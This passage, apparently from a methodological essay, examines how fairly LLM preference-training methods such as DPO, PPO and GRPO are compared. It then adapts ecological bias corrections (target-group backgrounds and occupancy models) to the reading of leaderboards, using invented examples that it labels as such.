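Li compares the result with research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images or other data while another tries to tell them from real examples. By Li's account, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) found that most GAN variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions, despite hundreds of papers claiming improvements. This is a useful precedent for doubting a long list of new methods that all claim to beat the same baseline. But finding no winner with five seeds does not show that the methods are equal.

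The choice of task also limits the study. The 19.3-point spread between methods shrank to 0.54 points on MATH, where each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the test could not rank the methods. On three general reasoning tests, every trained model scored within 0.3 points of the untrained one. It seems more likely that the methods tied because training on GSM8K had little effect on other tasks than because they are equally good.

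The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at school mathematics problems, which are convenient for studying training algorithms because the answers are easy to check. The results provide little evidence about which algorithm best teaches a model to be helpful or to refuse a dangerous request, and Li acknowledges that human preference data might give different rankings.

### Tuning every method

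*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tunes eight offline methods separately, including DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, instead of using one setting for all. It tries at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. It uses chat data and scores the models on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a summarisation task.

Tuning made a large difference to some methods. Adding a $\beta$ to the original loss of ASFT, a relative of ORPO, and tuning it raised the method's win rate on summarisation by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87.2%. The other seven methods ended between 90.2% and 92.6%. A comparison with fixed settings could easily have made ASFT look like a failure.

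The researchers also changed some of the methods they tuned. The original ORPO, which has a single training stage and no $\beta$ of this kind, scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Running SFT first as a separate stage raised ORPO's score to 24.1%. By the strict definition that Choi and colleagues use for optimisers, this two-stage version is a different method from the published ORPO. The result therefore shows that ORPO's loss can compete with DPO's, but not that the published recipe can.

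One difference remained after tuning, between pairwise and pointwise methods. The losses of the pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The other four methods are pointwise and push the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference, for a $p$-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

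The pairwise methods also won on Mistral 7B, but results were mixed on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The paper attributes the pairwise advantage to pointwise methods wasting some of the model's capacity by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together. The wasted capacity should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, since easy tasks leave capacity to spare and neither type of method learns much on very hard ones. The difference may not carry over to online methods, which the study did not test.

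### PPO against DPO

Two studies from 2024 found that PPO beat DPO. One of them, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues), compared the methods using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference data. PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, but its lead ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points and averaged only 0.7.

The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety also came almost entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

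A better reward model improved the average score of a model trained with PPO only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. The gain from picking the best of 16 responses rose from 5.8 points to 10.3, but the PPO-trained model's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The improvement was larger in mathematics, at 5 points on GSM8K.

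Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why PPO did badly in academic comparisons when the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used it successfully. They found that PPO needed large batches, rescaled estimates of how much better each response was than expected, and a reference model that is slowly updated to follow the model being trained. With all three, PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried. An earlier team that left these out could have run many PPO configurations and still concluded that DPO was better.

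They also gave a theoretical reason to doubt DPO. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, even if the model gives 90% of its probability to the third, which nobody has judged. PPO's drift penalty rules out this result because the reference model would never give the third response. The example is extreme, but Xu and colleagues also found that DPO did worse in practice when the preference data differed from what the model itself would write.

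In 2025, Spangher and colleagues found the opposite, with DPO well ahead of PPO. Their DPO was online, which probably reduced the problem with unfamiliar responses. Their model was also much smaller than the 13-billion-parameter one that Ivison and colleagues used, and they note that training against a reward model becomes harder when the reward model and the model being trained are both small. In describing their grid, they don't mention any of the three changes that Xu and colleagues found important for PPO. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, gave PPO better conditions than most developers face on some of the programming tasks, where they had exact rewards instead of a learned reward model's guesses.

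These studies all tried to treat the methods fairly, but they gave PPO different data, reward models, implementations and model sizes. Running each method the same number of times doesn't show which of those conditions is right for a comparison. The 2024 results are probably more relevant to a developer with an accurate reward and an experienced reinforcement-learning team, while the 2025 results are more relevant to someone training a small model with a weak reward model.

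Some of the disagreement may arise because some methods are harder to optimise. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that methods such as RLHF, which directly optimise a form of win rate, have theoretical advantages over DPO. In the paper's experiments, these methods did worse than the theory suggests because they were hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running such methods with several seeds, which a small equal budget may not allow. PPO could therefore have a higher best attainable score than DPO but still lose most comparisons in which each method gets only a few runs.

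Comparisons of PPO with GRPO are no more consistent. *AgentArk* (2026) used the same reward models for both and found PPO ahead in six of eight results, by at most 0.7 points. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools in several languages, with the same rewards and training budget for both methods, and found GRPO ahead by 8.5 points on correct calls. *AgentArk* attributes PPO's lead to the steadier estimates from its critic, while the other paper attributes GRPO's lead to comparing responses to the same prompt. Both explanations are plausible, but neither explains the other paper's result.

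### How much of the published spread survives

Papers that introduce new methods often report large differences among existing ones. *RePO* (2025), for example, compares several methods in four combinations of model and data. On AlpacaEval, the gap between the best and worst of IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO was 11 to 19 points, depending on the combination. On Arena-Hard, the gap among IPO, ORPO and SimPO was 3.9 to 11.6 points.

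The equal-grid study of offline methods also tested those three on Arena-Hard. After equal tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they averaged about 20% and were only 2.4 points apart, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points on each score. The closest match in *RePO* is the combination where the three methods averaged 18% and were 3.9 points apart. The spread after equal tuning was therefore about 60% as large. This is a rough estimate, since the two papers used different training data and *RePO* may have tuned its baselines too.

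Equal tuning did not always bring the methods this close. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard, while another pairwise method scored 15.9%. But IPO had the highest length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval for the same model, and ORPO did best overall on the larger Llama. Variants can therefore still differ after equal tuning, but no single variant was best in every comparison.

Some of the largest gaps probably come from failed runs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods on small models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, five methods averaged between 6.2 and 6.6, close to the model's 6.3 before training, but ORPO averaged 2.1. On another model of the same size, ORPO scored 4.7, tying with DPO and KTO. Because ORPO collapsed on only one of these two models, an unsuitable configuration seems a more likely cause than a general weakness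 in the method.

A new method usually leads the best older one by much less than the older ones differ among themselves, and that lead is less likely to survive when all methods get equal effort. *RePO* led its best baseline by 0.2 to 2.8 points on AlpacaEval. The new method in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) led by about 0.6 points on AlpacaEval, although by 2.6 on Arena-Hard. An AlpacaEval score typically has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If that noise were independent between runs, the best of 24 equally good configurations would beat a single run by about 1.6 points by luck. If only the new method was tuned, a lead of half a point is therefore no evidence that it is better.

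*InCo-DPO* (2025) ran a one-sided search, trying four learning rates for its own method but giving the baseline the settings recommended in an earlier paper. *Pre-DPO* was more careful and tuned each baseline separately. It tried seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of settings for SimPO, then four learning rates for the best two of each. That makes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, which is not exactly equal but should be close enough that uneven effort is a minor concern.

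Sometimes the older method has had more tuning. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that its method, without an extensive search, beat the best result SimPO had reached after several rounds of careful tuning. If so, the comparison understates the new method's advantage. The paper also reports a narrow loss to AlphaDPO, another DPO variant, on one of its models.

The best-supported differences are between broader groups of methods. Pairwise methods beat pointwise ones by about 5 points on Arena-Hard after equal tuning, at least on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Generating new responses during training also seems to help. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, and GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points in Li's study, but neither comparison equalised compute. At Li's prices, eight DPO configurations cost as much as one GRPO run. For the best of the eight to close the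 8.9-point gap, DPO's scores would need a standard deviation of about 6 points across configurations. No study has measured that variation on Li's task, so it is unknown how much of GRPO's lead would remain with equal compute.

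## Target-group background: using all records to estimate effort

Controlled comparisons cover only a few methods and tasks, so for most families the main evidence is still a leaderboard, which does not record effort. Ecologists who work from museum specimens and volunteers' sightings usually lack effort data too. A standard remedy is to estimate effort from the records of other species. If birdwatchers have reported almost no birds of any kind from a valley, they probably rarely go there, so the lack of warbler records is very weak evidence that warblers are absent.

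### How random background points mislead

To model where a species lives from presence-only data, ecologists divide a region into small cells and measure conditions such as temperature and rainfall in each. They mark the cells where someone recorded the species. Then they choose background points, a sample of cells that represents the conditions available to the species. A statistical model compares the two sets and rates conditions highly if they are more common among the records than in the background. Maxent is one of the most widely used models of this kind.

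Modellers commonly draw the background at random from the whole region. Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, describe what can go wrong. Suppose a region's roads follow its ridges, its towns stand on fertile soil, and people record a species near roads and towns. A model that compares these records with the random background will show a preference for ridges and fertile soil, even if the species lives all over the region.

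The hypothetical warbler was equally common near roads and far from them, but 18 of its 20 records came from within a kilometre of a road. Suppose this roadside zone covers a fifth of the region. With random background points, 90% of the records and 20% of the background lie near a road, a ratio of 4.5. The figures farther out are 10% and 80%, a ratio of 0.125. The model would rate roadside habitat 36 times as highly as the rest, only because people searched it 36 times as densely.

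If the background points instead come from the places where birdwatchers went, 90% of them also lie near a road. The ratio is then 1 in both zones, and the false preference disappears.

### Why the same bias cancels

Phillips and colleagues prove this more generally. Let $y = 1$ mean that the species is present in a cell, let $x$ stand for the conditions there, and let $c$ be the share of the training points that are records rather than background. With unbiased records and a random background, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a training point with conditions $x$ is a record:

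$$P(\text{record} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + r/P(y=1 \mid x)}, \qquad r = \frac{1-c}{c}\,P(y=1)$$

Since $r$ is the same for every cell, the model ranks the cells correctly, although its output is not the probability of presence. If $r$ is 0.1, for example, the model outputs 50% and 80% for cells where the species has a 10% and a 40% chance of being present.

If the records and the background both come only from visited cells, the same algebra holds with every probability restricted to those cells:

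$$P(\text{record} \mid x, \text{visited}) = \frac{1}{1 + r'/P(y=1 \mid x, \text{visited})}$$

Here $r'$ is another constant. The order is still right if $P(y=1 \mid x, \text{visited})$ equals $P(y=1 \mid x)$. This means that, among cells with the same measured conditions, people are no more likely to visit the ones where the species lives. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a pioneer plant that thrives on disturbed ground. It really is more common beside roads, where people look most, so the correction would fail unless the model included disturbance as a condition.

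Ecologists seldom know exactly where people searched. Phillips and colleagues therefore use the locations of all records from a target group, a set of species that people observe or collect by the same methods. Birds might form one group and vascular plants another.

### Testing the correction on 226 species

The researchers tried this on 226 species from two regions of Australia and from Ontario, New Zealand, South America and Switzerland. They trained the models on presence-only records, with a median of 57 per species, and tested them on separate surveys that had recorded presence or absence at each site.

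They scored each model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen site where the species is present above a randomly chosen site where it is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Average AUC rose for all four modelling methods:

| Modelling method | Random background | Target-group background |
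|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.728 | 0.757 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.728 | 0.754 |
| Generalised additive models | 0.699 | 0.737 |
| Multivariate adaptive regression splines | 0.696 | 0.726 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the choice of background mattered slightly more than the choice of modelling method. Changing the background raised AUC by about 0.031 on average, which was also the gap between the best and worst methods. Background mattered more clearly for their other measure, the correlation between predictions and survey results.

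The gain was larger where the records were more biased. It was especially large for some species in Ontario, where most records come from the populous south. For the golden-crowned kinglet, a bird that is widespread in the province, Maxent's AUC rose from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, with a random background to 0.84 with the target-group background. In South America, average AUC fell slightly for two of the methods, but chance could explain the drops.

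The gains may also have arisen because the survey sites tended to lie in the same kinds of places as the original records, so a target-group background trained the models on conditions like those in the test. Phillips and colleagues checked whether the gains across ten species groups followed the bias in the training records or the similarity between training and test sites. For Maxent, the gains followed the bias a little more closely, but for the other three methods they followed the similarity. With only ten groups the check is weak, and some of the improvement may well have come from this similarity.

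Later studies support the method, though. In *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models*, Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues (2024) compared older models with several neural networks on the same six regions. Without the correction, seven of the eight models they list had average AUCs between 0.718 and 0.723, so the choice among them hardly mattered. The correction raised the average AUC by 0.039 for Maxent and by 0.047 for the researchers' own network.

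In September, Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *SAGE*. They trained models on nearly 90 million records of 5,771 plant species and tested them on about 42,000 independent vegetation plots. One of their neural networks had an AUC of 80.1% with a random background, 84.5% with a mixture and 85.5% with a target-group background. Five standard modelling methods, all with target-group backgrounds, scored between 83.8% and 85.9%. In this study, the choice of background affected AUC more than the choice among those five methods.

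In *Target-group backgrounds prove effective at correcting sampling bias in Maxent models*, Barber, Ball and colleagues (2022) had a rare count of the visits hoverfly recorders made to each square kilometre of Great Britain, so they could compare each correction with one based on the true effort. The target-group background came closest, ahead of proxies such as human population density and travel time from cities, but it overcompensated in some places.

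### Biased records cannot check the correction

Phillips and colleagues tested Maxent without the surveys' absences by measuring how often a model rated a known presence site above a random site from the region. The result reversed, with the corrected models scoring 0.717 and the uncorrected ones 0.820.

The presence sites in the surveys were also concentrated in frequently visited areas. A model could therefore do well by rating those areas highly, whether or not the species preferred them. The corrected models lost this advantage. Phillips and colleagues suggest that an earlier study may have found a similar correction harmful because it tested models on presence-only data.

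Leaderboards have the same problem. A researcher might correct a ranking of method families for effort, then check the corrected ranking against the next batch of high-scoring submissions. If people keep trying the same families, the uncorrected ranking will probably predict that batch better.

### What each background recovers

Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, worked out what a model converges to as the number of records grows. In their notation, $f(x)$ is how common the species is under conditions $x$, $s(x)$ is how intensively people sample those conditions, and $a(x)$ is how common the whole target group is there, with all its species added together. Leaving aside constants, their results are:

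$$\text{random background} \rightarrow f(x) \times s(x), \qquad \text{target-group background} \rightarrow \frac{f(x)}{a(x)}$$

With a random background, the model recovers the species' abundance $f$ multiplied by effort $s$. With a target-group background, it recovers the ratio of the species' records, which are proportional to $f \times s$, to the group's records, which are proportional to $a \times s$, where $a$ is the group's abundance. Effort cancels, leaving $f/a$. The estimate is therefore unbiased only if $a$ is constant, meaning that the group as a whole is equally common under all conditions.

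Suppose a moth is equally common in woodland and farmland, but moths in general are four times as common in woodland. The correction would make this moth look four times as common in farmland. This error would remain however many people searched each habitat and however many records they collected. In simulations, Botella and colleagues found that the estimate moves away from the conditions where the target group is concentrated. They recommend choosing a target group that is abundant across as wide a range of conditions as possible, and avoiding the method for a species that lives at the margins of the group's range.

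Phillips and colleagues proposed counting each visited site once. Botella and colleagues change only this, counting every record instead. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) notes that counting each accessible cell equally does not correct for people visiting one accessible area more than another. On a leaderboard, counting each method family once, whether it had 150 submissions or one, would correct nothing, so the version that counts every record is the one to use.

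### A version for leaderboards

The application to leaderboards below is new, and its numbers are invented. A method family stands for a habitat, and a submission in the top 20 stands for a sighting of the species. The target group is all submissions. The correction compares a family's share of the top 20 with its share of all submissions.

Suppose a leaderboard has 200 submissions, of which 150 used DPO or one of its variants and 30 used online reinforcement learning, such as PPO or GRPO:

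| Family | All submissions | Top 20 | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and variants | 150 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 9.3% | 6–15% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 30 (15%) | 4 (20%) | 13.3% | 5–30% |
| Other methods | 20 (10%) | 2 (10%) | 10.0% | 3–30% |

DPO supplied three quarters of the submissions and holds 14 of the top 20 places, which is slightly below its share of submissions. A casual reader who looked only at the top 20 would probably call it the better family. Online reinforcement learning's share of the top places is a third larger than its share of submissions. Dividing each family's share of the top places by its share of submissions gives the same comparison as the success rates, because the result equals the family's success rate divided by the overall rate of 10%.

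The correction removes DPO's apparent lead but doesn't show that online reinforcement learning is better. If the two families were equally good, online reinforcement learning would take at least four of the 18 top places they share about 35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 9.3% and 13.3%, an analyst would need nearly 1,000 submissions from each family. The leaderboards for which counts are available have far fewer. Defining success as a place in the top 50 would give more data, but it would reward families that produce many decent models and few excellent ones.

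A success rate gives the chance that one attempt passes a chosen threshold. If attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 62% chance of producing at least one success at DPO's rate and a 76% chance at the rate for online reinforcement learning. Unlike a budget curve, a success rate does not show how far above the threshold the best model would be.

### Where a leaderboard has the advantage

A leaderboard is more informative than a list of sightings because it also records low-scoring submissions. In the example, 136 DPO submissions and 26 online reinforcement learning submissions fell outside the top 20. Each is a recorded failure, much like a survey visit that did not find the species. But when a target-group site has no record of a particular bird, the bird may have been there without anyone reporting it.

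Phillips and colleagues show how much recorded failures can help. They invented a species in Ontario and simulated observers who searched the south 50 times as intensively as the north. A model trained on both presences and absences produced a map close to the true one, while the map from a model trained on presences and a random background was only weakly related to the true one. Real collecting effort can be far more uneven, varying by a factor of tens of thousands.

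However, the model trained on absences still needed some effort everywhere and no unmeasured confounding, the two conditions described earlier. The success rate also needs both.

Uneven effort between families biases success rates less than best scores, because the number of attempts cancels out. Preferential sampling can still bias success rates a little, as it does average scores.

Duplicate submissions can also make the intervals too narrow. If one team submitted all four of the successful reinforcement-learning models, and they differ only in size, they are closer to one success than to four. To address a similar problem in ecology, Arens and colleagues merged repeated records of a species within each square kilometre, which removed 36% of the records and raised the average AUC of their basic neural network from 83.3% to 84.0%. An analyst could likewise merge a team's submissions that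 share a recipe, though deciding which recipes count as the same would take some judgement.

### Hidden failures can reverse the result

The success rates in the example are correct only if the list of submissions is a fair sample of attempts. In the notation of the earlier model of disclosure, where the subscript $f$ marks a method family, the expected number of submissions above a threshold $t$ is $p_f(t) \times n_f \times d_f(t)$. If $D_f$ is the share of all the family's attempts that people submit, good or bad, then the expected total is $n_f \times D_f$. Dividing one by the other gives approximately

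$$\text{observed success rate} \approx p_f(t) \times \frac{d_f(t)}{D_f}$$

The effort term, $n_f$, cancels out, but the effect of disclosure remains. The result is the leaderboard's version of $f/a$, with the chance that an attempt produces a visible success replacing $f$ and the chance that it produces any submission replacing $a$.

It does no harm for people to withhold results at random, because $d_f(t)$ and $D_f$ then fall together. The trouble comes when they submit good results more often than poor ones, and do so to different degrees in different families. Suppose that behind each reinforcement-learning submission there are four failed attempts that nobody submitted. The 30 submissions then represent 150 attempts, and the true success rate is 4 in 150:

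| Hidden failures per submission | DPO and variants | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None in either family | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Four for reinforcement learning only | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Four for DPO only | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Four in both families | 1.9% | 2.7% |

The leaderboard would look identical in all four cases. When failures are hidden at the same rate in both families, both success rates are too high but their ratio is right. When failures are hidden only for online reinforcement learning, DPO goes from slightly less successful than online reinforcement learning to more than three times as successful. Far fewer hidden failures would be enough to change the order, since 13 spread over 30 submissions would put the success rate for online reinforcement learning below DPO's.

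It is hard to guess which method family has more unreported runs. A DPO run takes little compute, so a developer may try a grid of settings and submit the best result. Reinforcement-learning runs take more compute, which should limit the number discarded, but the companies with enough compute for them may also do the most private testing.

We can't settle this from the leaderboard's own data. *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (2013), which analyses chance sightings of whooping cranes, explains that presence-only records contain no information about how likely people were to detect an animal. That probability has to be estimated from other data, which for a leaderboard might be training logs, a survey of developers or a count of private tests.

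Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, explain when a statistical model can separate the two influences without such help. Suppose koalas choose where to live by elevation alone, and people's chance of reporting them depends only on distance from a road. An analyst can then adjust for roads and still learn which elevations koalas prefer. But the analyst can't tell from the same records whether koalas avoid roads, because a shortage of sightings far from roads could mean either that fewer koalas live there or that people report fewer of those that do.

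For leaderboards, the method family corresponds to the road. It may affect both how often an attempt succeeds and how often people disclose a failure, so an analyst cannot separate the two effects using the data. The problem would be easier if disclosure depended only on something else that the leaderboard recorded, such as whether a company or a university made the submission. An analyst could then compare families within each type of organisation. That assumption seems doubtful, because people probably disclose middling scores more often for new methods than for DPO.

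A shortage of submissions is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* points out that a target-group background cannot distinguish inaccessible places from places where the whole group is scarce. Likewise, a family with five submissions may have had only five attempts, or a hundred that mostly failed and never appeared. The paper addresses the ecological problem by pooling the records with planned surveys.

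### When only successes appear

The correction works worst when the leaderboard lists only good results. Suppose developers submit a model only if it scores above 60, and an analyst counts scores above 70 as successes. Two families have had 100 attempts each (again, the numbers are invented):

| Family | Attempts | Submitted (above 60) | Above 70 | Success rate on the leaderboard | True success rate |
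|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 100 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| Weaker | 100 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 3% |

The stronger family is more than three times as likely to produce a score above 70, but the correction ranks it second. It has 40 submissions because of its merit, not because it received more effort, so dividing by that number removes most of what the analyst was trying to measure. The same error made the moth look like a farmland species. The uncorrected count of ten successes to three would have been right here, because the two families received equal effort.

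Published tables can have this problem even if the full leaderboard does not. The RewardBench paper's table lists only the 20 best open models, so it doesn't show how many classifiers or DPO models ranked lower. Treating the top seven as successes would give classifiers a success rate of 88% (seven of eight) and DPO models 0% (none of nine), but those rates would count only models that had already reached the top 20.

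### Choosing the target group

Botella and colleagues leave open which target group is best, and researchers still have several plausible options. A July 2026 paper on ocean microbes, *Nitrogen fixation rates increase with diazotroph richness in the global ocean*, defined total, group-specific and cruise-specific target groups.

On a leaderboard, the target group could be every submission, or only those with a similar base model, size or date. The choice can reverse which method has the higher success rate. In the example with 200 submissions, suppose 50 of the DPO models and 25 of the reinforcement-learning models used a recent base model, and these took 12 and 4 of the top 20 places. DPO's success rate among recent models would then be 24%, compared with 16% for online reinforcement learning. DPO trailed in the full table only because most of its submissions used older models. The narrower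 group is fairer here, but it leaves 25 reinforcement-learning submissions instead of 30.

It also matters that people collect the whole group by the same methods. If a target group on RewardBench combined the DPO chat models with the purpose-built classifiers, those chat models would count as failed attempts to build a reward model, and DPO's success rate would come out too low. A better group would contain only models that their developers meant to use as reward models, if people could identify them from the documentation.

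An analyst could repeat the calculation with different target groups and assumptions about hidden failures. If one family stayed ahead every time, that would be fairly good evidence in its favour. In the invented example the order changes easily, so we can safely conclude only that DPO's 14 top places do not show it is the better method.

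## Occupancy models: telling failure from too few attempts

Three failures in three attempts and twenty failures in twenty attempts both give a success rate of 0%, but twenty failures are much better evidence that a method family cannot reach the required score. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey ponds for toads. If they hear no toads on three visits, the pond may have none, or the toads may have been quiet on those evenings. Occupancy models estimate two probabilities separately: occupancy, the probability that the species lives at a site, and detection probability, the chance that one visit finds the species if it lives there.

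### Toads that nobody heard

MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, set out the standard version. Observers visit each site several times and write down a 1 if they detect the species and a 0 if they don't. Let $\psi$ be the probability that the species occupies a site, and $p_t$ the probability that visit $t$ detects it there if it does. Suppose observers hear toads on the second and fourth of five visits. The toads must be present, so the probability of the record 01010 is

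$$\psi\,(1-p_1)\,p_2\,(1-p_3)\,p_4\,(1-p_5)$$

A record of five zeros has two possible explanations. Either the toads were there and every visit missed them, or there were no toads. The probability adds the two together:

$$\psi \prod_{t=1}^{5}(1-p_t) + (1-\psi)$$

Multiplying these terms over all the sites gives the likelihood, and the estimates are the values of $\psi$ and $p$ that make it as large as possible. If the detection probability is the same everywhere, and observers visit each of $N$ sites $T$ times and make $d$ detections at $s$ of them, the likelihood is

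$$L(\psi,p) = \psi^{s}\,p^{d}\,(1-p)^{sT-d}\,\big[\psi(1-p)^T + (1-\psi)\big]^{N-s}$$

The repeat visits allow us to estimate $p$. *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* (Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with 200 sites, each visited twice. The totals imply that observers found the species on both visits at 54 sites and on only one at 26. An average visit therefore found it at 67 sites, and at 54 of those the other visit found it too, so the detection probability $p$ is 54/67, or about 81%. Two visits would miss an occupied site about 4% of the time, so the species probably lives at about 83 sites, although observers found it at only 80.

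The correction was much larger for American toads than for spring peepers, a small frog. In 2000, volunteers listened for calling frogs and toads at 32 wetlands in Maryland, for three minutes at a time after sundown. MacKenzie and colleagues dropped three wetlands that had no visits during the toads' calling season. Volunteers visited the other 29 about nine times each on average and heard toads at 10 of them (34%). The model estimated occupancy at 0.49, which is 44% above the observed share, or about four more wetlands. The standard error was about 0.13, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. For spring peepers, the estimate was 0.85 and the observed share was 0.83, so volunteers had probably missed very few of them.

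MacKenzie and colleagues also tested the model on simulated surveys. It gave good estimates when the detection probability was at least 0.3 and each site had at least five visits. With only two visits, the detection probability had to be about 0.5. When detection was poor, the estimated occupancy sometimes reached 100%, because the data contained too little information to separate empty sites from sites where every visit had missed the species. They advise distrusting an estimate close to 100% if the detection probability is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits.

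Many real surveys are near these limits. *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology* reviewed published studies. Among those that estimated detection probabilities, the median of each study's lowest estimate was 0.29, and 70% had at least one estimate below 0.5. *Designing occupancy studies* recommends at least three visits to each site even when detection is easy.

### What a run of failures shows

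The leaderboard version is again new and uses invented numbers. A site is one combination of method family, base model, dataset and task, such as DPO on a particular 7-billion-parameter model, trained on UltraFeedback and scored on Arena-Hard. The family occupies the site if it can pass a stated score there. Each attempt is a visit, and the detection probability is the chance that one attempt passes that score, given that the family can.

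An occupancy model splits a family's success rate into the share of sites where the family can pass and the chance that each attempt at those sites passes. If 10% of a family's attempts pass, it might be able to pass at half of all sites with a 20% chance per attempt, or at every site with a 10% chance. A developer who makes ten attempts at a new site would have a 45% chance of at least one pass in the first case and a 65% chance in the second. The target-group correction cannot separate these cases because it uses only the overall success rate. An occupancy model can separate them if people have made several attempts at the same sites.

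At a single site where every attempt has failed, the calculation is short. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, use Bayes' theorem to find the chance that a species is present after $n$ visits without a detection. For a method family, the same formula is

$$P(\text{can pass} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{\psi(1-p)^n}{\psi(1-p)^n + (1-\psi)}$$

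Here $\psi$ is the prior probability, meaning the chance that the family can pass as judged before anyone tries. If $\psi$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.2, three failures reduce the chance to 34% and twenty reduce it to 1%. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Failures | Prior 0.5, detection 0.2 | Prior 0.9, detection 0.2 | Prior 0.5, detection 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
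| 3 | 34% | 82% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 49% | 37% |
| 20 | 1% | 9% | 26% |

A capable family with a detection probability of 0.2 has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, but the chance that a family with three failures is capable also depends on the prior. Wintle and colleagues call confusing these two probabilities the inverse fallacy and cite several ecological papers that they think made this mistake. They recommend basing the prior on earlier surveys of similar places. In one of their examples, with a detection probability of 0.3, it takes 13 failed visits to be 99% sure that a species is absent if the prior is 0.5, but only seven if past records suggest a prior of 0.1.

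For a method family, the equivalent of past records would be its results on similar base models and tasks. DPO has many such results, but a new method has almost none, and its inventors may well suggest a higher prior than its competitors would.

The number of failures needed to dismiss a family depends even more on the detection probability. Starting from a prior of 0.5, an analyst who wants to be 95% sure that a family can't pass would need 5 failures if the detection probability is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.2 and 58 if it is 0.05. At the run times in Li's study, 14 failures would take about 5 GPU-hours with DPO and 39 with GRPO. Families that take longer to run are therefore more likely to stay in doubt, or to be judged ineffective after only a few attempts.

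### How leaderboards break the assumptions

The model assumes that occupancy stays fixed between visits. To make this plausible, MacKenzie and colleagues used only the nights between the first and last time anyone heard a toad that year. On a leaderboard, the base models keep changing. Pooling attempts across them would let ten failures on an old model count against a family that works well on a new one. Treating each base model as a separate site avoids this, but leaves few attempts at each. MacKenzie and colleagues suggested extending their model to surveys over several years, with species appearing at some sites and vanishing from others between seasons. A generation of base models could be treated as a season, but this adds quantities to estimate from the same few attempts.

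Results can improve because the detection probability has risen, even if occupancy has stayed the same. DPO presumably could have passed a reasonable score before its users lowered the learning rate in autumn 2023, but an attempt at the old rate was less likely to show it.

Visits must also be independent, which is doubtful when teams copy one another's settings. Suppose twenty failed attempts used only four different configurations, and each copy was bound to fail if the original did. The twenty failures then count as only four, and the family's chance of being able to pass is 29%, not 1%. Failures in a systematic search are stronger evidence than independent failures because the search tries each configuration only once. If a capable family would have 5 passing configurations in a grid of 25, then failures at 21 different configurations would prove that the family is not capable on that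 grid.

Differences in skill and compute cause a similar problem. Suppose half of all teams have a 38% chance of passing on each attempt with a capable family, and the other half have a 2% chance, for an average of 20%. One team makes all twenty attempts at a site and fails every time. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of team it was should still estimate a 25% chance that the family can pass. Using the 20% average would give an estimate of 1%.

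Ecologists can allow for such differences if they record what causes them. MacKenzie and colleagues let the probability of detection vary with air temperature. In surveys of an Australian tree frog analysed by Wintle and colleagues, people with spotlights detected the frog on 56% of visits to occupied streams, and automatic recorders on 35%. In the best habitat, it took about 9 failed spotlight searches or 18 failed recordings to be 95% sure that the frog was absent. An analyst could likewise give less weight to failures from teams with little compute, but leaderboards rarely list a team's compute, and nobody records its skill.

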